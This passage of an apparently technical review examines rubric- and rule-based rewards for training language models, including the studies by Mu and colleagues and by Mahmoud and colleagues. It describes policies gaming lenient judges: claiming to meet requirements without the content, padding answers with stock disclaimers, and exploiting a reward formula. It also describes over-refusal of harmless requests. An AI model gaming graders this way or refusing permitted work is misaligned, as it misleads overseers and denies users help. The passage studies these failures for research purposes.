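| Helpfulness score | | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank the replies in the reverse of the correct order. With all weights at zero, the hinge losses are 1.5 for A over B, 2.5 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. With the weights in the table, every loss is zero, and A scores exactly the required one point above B.

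If the judge overlooks the insult in reply B, the penalty of 1.5 disappears, B's total rises to 2.9, and it beats A. Training will then reinforce refusals that insult the user. A partial error can have the same effect because the grade is a probability. B overtakes A when the probability the judge assigns to judgmental language falls below one third. Any rewording that lowers this probability raises the reward slightly, so the policy can move towards the error in small steps.

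### How accurate the judge was

Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with a small fraction of its compute. In the table, a ranking error is a comparison in which a flawed reply gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Judge | Share of largest judge's compute | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
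|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The ranking errors are surprisingly low given how often the smaller judges were wrong about single propositions. One likely reason is that the fit can make use of verdicts that are usually wrong by reversing their sign. For example, the medium judge was right only 29 percent of the time about whether a reply states an inability to comply. Another likely reason is that most errors don't change the order of the replies. Even the large judge, at 93.6 percent accuracy, would grade all fifteen propositions for a hard refusal correctly only about 37 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

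These numbers probably overstate the judge's performance. The researchers measured accuracy on the same labelled replies they had used to tune the prompts. For the ranking test, they had used the judge's own grades, among other filters, to confirm that each synthetic reply had the intended faults, so the test was less likely to include replies that the judge graded wrongly. A policy's replies are not filtered this way during training.

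Splitting the behaviour policy into propositions makes the judge's task easier, but the judge still decides whether each one is true. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) criticises such decisions as opaque and inconsistent between runs. It also cites a study of two commercially used judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but showed severe position bias, a consistent error of the kind a model can learn in training.

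### Safety and over-refusal

The experiments compared three policies. The helpful-only baseline had no safety data. The human-feedback baseline added replies that experienced annotators had written or rated. The third policy used the rules and, before reinforcement learning, learned to imitate the ideal synthetic replies.

| Policy | Safe, human evaluation | Did not over-refuse, human evaluation | Safe on WildChat, rule-based grading | Safe on WildChat, Llama Guard 2 |
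|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 85.7% |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.2% |

The human-feedback policy was the safest, but it refused about 15 percent of the harmless requests. The policy trained with rule-based rewards was a little less safe but avoided most of those refusals. The human evaluators were researchers on the team who did not know which model had written each reply. Only 70 of their prompts called for a hard refusal. Scores on four general capability tests were about the same for all three policies.

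The first human-feedback baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, and so had a perfect safety score. The annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals to harmless requests, and the reward model scored refusing almost as highly as helping. Safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals as low-ranked examples and retraining. The rules avoid this failure because they directly lower the reward for refusing a harmless request, whatever the balance of examples.

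The rules also corrected a biased reward model. In ablations with a medium-sized policy, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by about 16 percentage points.

In those ablations, safety stayed roughly constant as the judge got larger, while over-refusals fell. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest judge, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues think small judges mainly encourage refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, while somewhat better judges teach it to refuse less often but can't yet reward good style. Measuring safety alone would therefore have missed most of the difference between a poor judge and a good one.

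Training on a larger share of safety prompts made the policy safer but slightly more prone to over-refuse. Refusal style improved the most. Changing the ratio of prompts that called for a hard refusal to those that called for compliance made safety and over-refusal rise or fall together.

### Whether the second reward model helps

The helpfulness score could limit exploitation of the rules, because a model trained on human preferences should give a lower score to a reply that satisfies every proposition but is badly written or beside the point. Mu and colleagues ran one relevant experiment, in which the policy received only the rule reward on safety prompts. The share of harmless requests that it did not refuse fell from 93.7 to 91.3 percent, and safety hardly changed. (The appendix prints some of these results under the wrong headings, so this interpretation follows the main text.) Both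 percentages have standard errors above one point, so the drop is weak evidence that the helpfulness score helped, and the experiment did not test for exploitation.

The policy can also exploit faults in the helpfulness score. The rules can add or subtract only a limited amount, because every grade lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are fixed, but a learned reward model has no such limit. In the car example, a harmful reply beats the polite refusal once its helpfulness score passes 4.4. Ordinary replies may never score that high, and the weights were adequate for the synthetic replies, but a policy in training may eventually write a reply that does.

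Giving the rules more weight would delay this, but the policy would refuse more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand, first at a low level and then ten times higher, and called the second setting "overoptimized". Compared with fitted weights, the higher setting raised safety from 94.5 to 98.6 percent but lowered the share of harmless requests that the policy did not refuse from 93.7 to 87.7 percent. This drop shows the effect of an overly strong rule reward rather than overoptimization during training.

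For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so helpfulness can no longer outweigh it. A refusal can still get a good reward by offering safe alternatives, which Mu and colleagues' rules for hard refusals had penalised as extra content. But multiplying makes the reward depend more on a single judgment. If the judge wrongly gives a severely harmful reply a safety score of 1 instead of 0, and its helpfulness score is 0.9, its reward is 0.9 instead of 0.

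*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines both approaches. It adds rewards for safety and for answering sensitive but permissible requests, then sets the sum to zero if the model invents a safety rule and presents it as one it looked up.

### Whether training ran long enough

In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used each safety prompt only once in reinforcement learning and reported averages over five checkpoints near the end. They didn't plot scores against training steps or KL divergence. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a policy began to exploit the judge late in the run, or would have done so with twice the training.

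The WildChat results, on unsafe prompts from a public collection of user conversations, provide a partial check on whether the policy learned to fool the training judge about disallowed content. If it had, its safety score should be much higher under the rule-based grading than under Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta. The two scores differ by less than one point for the policy trained on the rules and by about one point for the human-feedback policy, which never trained against this judge. So there is no sign of exploitation on safety by the end of the run. Refusal style had no comparable check because it was measured with the propositions themselves. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the propositions in the evaluation can produce correlated errors.

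Wang and Xiong (2025) tracked a similar reward over a longer training run in *AutoRule*. They had a reasoning model explain why one answer in a pair was better, extracted general rules from its reasoning, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge to check each rule. The reward was the share of rules satisfied, rescaled and added to the score of a learned reward model. Training lasted two full passes through the data, during which GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with those of its starting model. Two policies trained on the learned reward model alone began to decline after step 52, one of them despite a length penalty, while the policy trained with rules held steady.

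The rules may deserve only part of the credit. Another policy without them also held steady on this test, trained with settings that included a larger KL penalty and a lower learning rate. *AutoRule* also instructed its judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise, which counters a well-known weakness of learned reward models. In a separate comparison with GPT-4 that corrected for length, the full method won 21.6 percent of the time. Two runs without the conciseness instruction, the rescaling or both won 14.5 and 16.5 percent, below the 16.8 percent for the best policy without rules. GPT-4o judged only 128 examples at each checkpoint, so small changes in the curves mean little.

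Mu and colleagues warn more about the limits of rules and the loss of human oversight than about long training. They expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and would leave qualities like coherence to human preference data. They also warn that moving feedback from people to a language model reduces human oversight and can magnify the model's biases. Developers should therefore measure the judge's accuracy and bias, and consider keeping some human data.

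### Constitutions turned into questions

Later systems applied the same idea to broader principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) derives many of its criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and gives each an adjustable weight, so that developers can see their trade-offs. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models to expand three principles, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, into 167 questions under 40 headings. Of these questions, 42 are yes-or-no checks, and the rest are answered with a grade from A to F.

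An answer that fails a check scores −1 for that heading. Otherwise, its score is its lowest grade under the heading. The scores are averaged within each principle, and the reward is the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three principles. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for harm, much as in the product that OpenAI uses.

After 100 GRPO updates on harmful prompts, the policy gave unsafe answers 18.7 percent of the time on six safety benchmarks, according to Llama Guard 3. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, the rate was 34.9 percent after 100 steps and 18.4 percent after 800. The GRPO policy also refused fewer harmless requests than the DPO policy at either point. These step counts don't include the grading work, which took 13,360 judge requests per GRPO update (167 questions for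 each of 80 answers).

Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might exploit quirks of the judge, but they overstate the protection when they argue that it would have to exploit "all 167 classifiers" at once. A single model with 8 billion parameters answers all the questions, so a phrase that makes it lenient can make many of its answers more favorable. With GRPO, a response may also beat the others in its group by scoring better under only a few headings.

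One trick can satisfy many criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy trained on science questions with rubrics, which increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements without providing the content. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 percent of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers with an instruction to give no credit for the claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A policy that had started from a different kind of pretraining on a teacher's feedback rarely made such claims, and its score barely changed. Training in *QA-LIGN* stopped after 100 updates, and the paper doesn't track the judge's scores against an independent judge's, so its results can't show whether its policy would have found a similar trick. Its questions also leave out some faults, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies can exploit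 such gaps in prompt-specific rubrics.

*QA-LIGN* has another weakness, which the policy can exploit without fooling the judge. The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge scores both texts between −1 and 1. The reward is the sum of the two scores plus ten times any improvement. If the draft scores R₁ and the revision scores higher, at R₂, the reward is 11R₂ − 9R₁, so a worse draft increases the reward for the same revision. A perfect draft with a perfect revision gets 2, while the worst possible draft with a perfect revision gets 20. Dineen and colleagues saw harmful content persist in the drafts and expected longer training to remove it, but their formula rewards the policy for keeping it. The safety benchmarks scored only the revision, so they would not have revealed this problem.

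## Rubric training with weak and strong judges

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies against judges of four sizes, but they reported only averages from near the end of training. To find out when a judge's errors start to matter, researchers have to repeat the same training with different judges and check the answers along the way. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI did this by training the same policy once against a weak judge and once against a strong one, while a panel of three stronger models graded the answers throughout. This part of their study covers judges that mark unmet criteria as met, and another part covers rubrics that mislead even when the judge applies them correctly.

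### Two judges and a panel

All four GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. Two used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. Every run made five passes through its prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and a small KL penalty. The two runs in each subject differed only in the training judge.

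The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject, then compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The figures below are percentages of all verdicts.

| Candidate | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
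|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the weak judge was GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is weak only by comparison, since Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse, wrongly accepting about a third of all criteria. GPT-4o-mini is also a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues had used it as their training judge and it costs much less to run than GPT-OSS-120B.

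GPT-4o-mini has an agreement rate of 83 percent, but it is wrong more often on the criteria it accepts, and only those earn reward. In a separate analysis of medical prompts, the panel credited the untrained policy with about 29 percent of the rubric weight. If we assume that 29 of every 100 criteria are met, GPT-4o-mini misses 6.8 of these and wrongly accepts 10.3 others, so almost a third of the 32.5 it accepts are wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 4.8 wrong out of 30.6, or about 16 percent. These figures are rough, but they show that a large share of the reward under the weak judge was already unearned before training began.

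### The exploitation rate

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, and both raise its score. To separate the two effects, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in its subject, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers using identical instructions.

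A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The new credit is *incorrect* if all three panel judges mark the criterion as not met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. The sums are over all criteria of all test prompts.

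The invented example below has a single prompt, in which someone asks how to treat a minor burn.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Warns against both ice and butter | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three signs that call for a doctor | 3 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
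| Recommends a non-stick dressing | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Mentions tetanus vaccination | 2 | not met | not met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The only one that all three panel judges reject is the one about ice and butter, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40 percent. The proxy reward rises from 5/17 (0.29) to 15/17 (0.88). The reference score, which credits a criterion only if all three judges accept it, is 8/17 (0.47).

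The panel is split on the warning signs, which lowers the reference score but doesn't count as exploitation. If two rejections out of three were enough to count as exploitation, the exploitation rate would be 70 percent. The measure is conservative in this respect, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

The exploitation rate could rise during training even if the total number of wrong credits stayed the same. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose its credit and regain it without the policy having learned anything. Once real improvement slows, such criteria make up more of the new credits. A rising rate is therefore convincing evidence of growing exploitation only if the reference score has also stopped improving.

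### What happened during training

When the policy was trained with the weak judge, that judge's score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end, the panel found that the policy's answers lacked most of what the weak judge was newly giving them credit for.

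Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close. The exploitation rate ranged from 15 to 21 percent in medicine and from 19 to 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The medical figures are close to the 16 percent calculated above for the untrained policy, as expected if training did little to make the policy exploit this judge's errors.

The next table shows the panel's scores for the two weak-judge runs and both medical runs' scores on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria.

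| Step | Panel, medicine, weak judge | Panel, science, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The declines are modest. From its peak to step 450, the panel score lost about 15 percent of its gain in medicine and 9 percent in science. On HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak-judge policy lost 25 percent of its gain after its peak, but by their scores it gained 0.078 and then lost 0.015, which is 19 percent.

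The weak-judge policy was also worse well before it began to decline. At step 200, when it was at its best, the strong-judge policy already scored higher, and the strong-judge policy kept improving until about step 350. By step 450 it led by 0.039. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have recovered 0.015 of that gap. The other 0.024, more than half, came from improvements the weak-judge policy never learned.

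The weak judge's tendency to accept too much probably explains part of the pattern. Wrongly rejecting a good answer withholds a reward, but wrongly accepting a vague answer gives the policy an easy way to earn one. Writing a vague sentence about warning signs takes less medical knowledge than naming three correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous and can make training stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. The higher starting rate in science fits this explanation, because GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted nearly twice as many criteria there as in medicine.

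The problem persisted in larger policies. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near the same exploitation rate of 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the weak judge's scores for all three sizes converged. A developer who saw only the training scores would have had little reason to pay for a larger model.

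Another Scale AI paper, *Rubric Dropout*, includes runs without its proposed remedy, and they show the same rise and fall. The policy was Qwen3-8B, the training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the reference score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. That drop was far larger than the one Mahmoud and colleagues saw in science, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected at most 3.1 percent of criteria, so nearly all of its error came from giving too much credit.

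### Three kinds of wrong credit

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence, without mentioning the topic, on what the training judge had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these sentences into categories, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to one of them.

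*Partly met compound criteria* made up 36.0 percent of the cases. For example, a judge might accept a criterion that requires the answer to recommend checking both blood pressure and kidney function when the answer mentions only blood pressure. Nearly all of these cases had a missing part like this, and a few involved a list with too few items. The judges made these errors even though the grading instructions explicitly told them to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, apart from lists introduced by phrases such as "for example".

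In another 34.6 percent, the judge took *implied content as stated*. For example, a criterion might require the answer to say that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the judge infers this warning from an answer that only says pregnant women should talk to their doctor before taking any medicine. In about half of this group, the answer included the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

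The remaining 29.4 percent were cases of *loose matching*, mostly by topic. For example, one medical rubric requires a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A lenient judge might accept an answer that says only that the blood changes during pregnancy and that anaemia is common, because it is on the right topic. Less often, the judge accepted a related concept in place of the one the criterion named.

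These groups overlap. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the answer leaves out the reason, the case could count as a partly met compound or as a missing supporting element. Counting all missing supporting elements as partly met compounds would raise that group's share from 36 to about 53 percent. The practical lesson would be much the same, since in both cases the judge gives credit for an answer that meets only part of the criterion.

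The mix of errors hardly changed during training. It was also similar across both subjects and both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. The stable mix during training suggests that the policies exploited the same kinds of leniency more and more often, rather than finding new ones. Developers could therefore use an early checkpoint to learn which errors to expect, and rewrite criteria accordingly, for example by splitting a compound criterion in two. The similarity between the judges also suggests that a stronger judge will make fewer errors of each kind without eliminating any kind entirely.

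Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of grading by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. Their evidence is thin, since both judges come from OpenAI and graded the same kinds of criteria. The rubrics may also partly explain why the mix of errors is stable. About half of the rubric weight in medicine goes to specific assertions, and if the share of compound or very precise criteria stays constant, the mix of errors may too.

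Grading all the criteria in one call may have added to the errors, but probably only slightly for these rubrics. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well judges grade single criteria for instruction following, found that judges do better with one criterion at a time than with a whole checklist, and that even widely used judges struggle with hard criteria. However, when Mahmoud and colleagues had their graders assess each medical criterion separately, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

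### The self-internalization gap

Tracking the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade 300 answers at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

For this calculation, the researchers put the rubric for each of the 300 test prompts into the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers. The policy then assigns a probability to every token of these answers twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the prompt. For each token, the researchers subtract the log probability with the rubric from the log probability without it. They average these differences over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers.

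Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 when the policy has the rubric and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2 when it doesn't. The differences in log probability are −0.69, 0 and −0.69, so the gap, which is their average, is −0.46. If the policy later gives the tokens the same probabilities with and without the rubric, the gap is zero. The gap is normally negative because text that the policy wrote with the rubric tends to be more probable with it. The gap with its sign reversed estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

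As the gap moves towards zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric. Rubric training should achieve this, since users will ask questions without supplying a rubric. If the policy instead learns phrases that raise a lenient judge's scores but that it would not use to meet the rubric, the gap stops closing or widens again.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. The panel gave such answers from both weak-judge runs average scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the rubric. Without it, neither weak-judge policy scored above 0.38 at any checkpoint in the table, so the target answers scored much higher throughout.

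Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed, while under the strong judge it kept closing to the end. In every main run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in all four runs, so in the weak runs it gave no signal to stop.

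To use the gap, a developer would save the policy regularly, wait until the gap had stopped closing for several checkpoints, and go back to the checkpoint where it was closest to zero. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the developer would have chosen steps 250, 200 and 325 for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies, whose reference scores peaked at steps 250, 200 and 400. Choosing by the gap would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of reference score, compared with between 0.45 and 1.81 points when choosing by the training judge's score. The benefit is small because the reference scores fell only slightly after their peaks.

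Longer answers probably don't explain why the gap narrowed. A policy could in principle narrow it without improving, by learning to fill longer answers with predictable headings and stock phrases. But the gap should then have narrowed more under the weak judge, where answers grew more, and instead it stopped narrowing there. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, and in science to 2.4 and 1.6 times.

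The gap uses the rubric as its standard, so it cannot reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't penalize. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still narrowing at the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on most prompts.

### The panel is made of models too

All of these exploitation rates depend on the panel being right when it rejects a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts against those of medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", here on a scale from 0 to 100. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of the true cases of that kind that it finds.

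| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' verdicts confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker training judge. But GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and slightly better than GPT-5.4, so when the panel rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted, the panel may often have been wrong. Some of the steady 15 to 28 percent exploitation rate under the strong judge is therefore probably just disagreement between graders of similar quality. This makes that finding much less secure than the finding that exploitation grew under the weak judge.

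For the same reason, the rates are not strictly lower bounds. Requiring a unanimous rejection protects against one eccentric panel member but not against an error that all three share. Shared errors are likely, because each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95 percent of verdicts, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. However, the panel agrees with the experts about as much as human graders agree with each other in other studies, so human verdicts would not settle every case either.

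The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these judges, so the panel's accuracy on the policy's answers from late in training is unknown. HealthBench provides some outside support because physicians wrote its criteria, although GPT-4.1 did the grading. OpenAI, which made GPT-4.1, also made both training judges and one panel member, so shared preferences could affect several of the measurements. Still, a constant bias would not explain why the weak-judge policy's HealthBench score rose and then fell.

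Each configuration had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the results vary with the choice of test prompts, but not with the random seed used in training. Gupta and Joshi list the study among several whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge. The direction of the effect is credible, because exploitation rose under GPT-4o-mini in two subjects and with three sizes of policy, and *Rubric Dropout* found a similar divergence with another policy and reference judge. The exact step of the peak is much less certain. In medicine, the panel's scores at steps 250 and 350 differed by only 0.0003, so a second run could easily have moved the peak by a hundred steps.

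### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

The study compared only two judges, so it cannot show that accuracy caused the difference in training results. GPT-OSS-120B, unlike GPT-4o-mini, also reasons before it answers. Other studies that compared more judges found a fairly weak relation between accuracy and training results.

A larger judge does not necessarily train a better policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters trained policies of about the same quality as one with 235 billion or a proprietary frontier model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from a judge with 1.7 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. They trained a simple classifier to read verdicts from the small model's internal activations, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels, instead of having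 the model write them. On science answers, this judge had a macro-F1 score of 0.835, compared with 0.609 for the written verdicts of the 8B model. The policy it trained reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the 8B judge, which also needed 10.7 times as much computing time for grading.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found cases where a judge's accuracy did not predict how well the policies trained with it scored. They trained small policies on medical and science rubrics, repeated their runs, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. One policy, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 0.260 on HealthBench after training with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.261 with the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it as met or not met. This made its verdicts less accurate in all four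 settings, but the resulting policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

Finer ratings probably helped because they produce fewer groups in which every answer gets the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. A judge used for training therefore has to distinguish between answers as well as grade them correctly. However, many of the differences were small, and scores taken after training don't show whether a policy had peaked earlier. These results don't rule out that policies increasingly exploit a weak judge, especially in longer runs.

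For mathematics questions with known answers, *VerifyBench* (2025) found a closer relation between the judge's accuracy and the policy's improvement. More accurate judges led to larger gains, and weak ones could leave the policy worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with at most 81 percent accuracy pushed the policy below its starting point, while those with at least 92 percent improved it. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B agree with the panel at rates close to these two levels, but the thresholds don't apply directly here, because the policies trained under GPT-4o-mini stayed above their starting scores on both the panel's grading and HealthBench.

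Even a judge that is accurate before policy training can fail during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was fine-tuned to check mathematics answers and did well on a fixed test set. After about 450 training iterations, its scores diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, the reference judge. The policy's accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed. Runs with an untrained judge or a simple rule-based checker remained stable, so performance on the fixed test did not predict which judge would fail.

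## Rubric training when the rubric leaves things out

A better judge can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. For 500 prompts, the three models on their reference panel compared the policy's final answers with the untrained model's, once using the rubrics and once without them.

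The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when grading without them. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote, the verdict with rubrics favoured the trained policy and the verdict without them favoured the untrained one. Lack of grading skill can't explain the disagreement, because the same models gave both sets of verdicts.

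### What improved and what got worse

The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating. They saw every pair in both orders.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
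| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy learned to cover more of what a question calls for, but its answers nearly tripled in length, and every rating except completeness fell.

The overall ratings of policies trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for those trained with the strong judge. (The 0.95 differs from the table, probably because only GPT-5.4 rated all four runs.) The better judge prevented much of the decline, especially in science, but the science policy trained with it still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model.

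### Rewards for presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining damage comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check, then measured how often the medical policy met each kind. The figures below are percentages.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
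| Makes a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The first five kinds of criteria reward the presence of something and carry 90.2 percent of the weight, while the last two reward the absence of a fault and carry 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

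The imbalance arises because rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way in which an answer might mislead or ramble. A policy can easily earn some of this credit with disclaimers, since a stock sentence about seeing a doctor satisfies the criterion whether or not the advice around it is sound. Disclaimers improved more than any other kind of criterion, yet the judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

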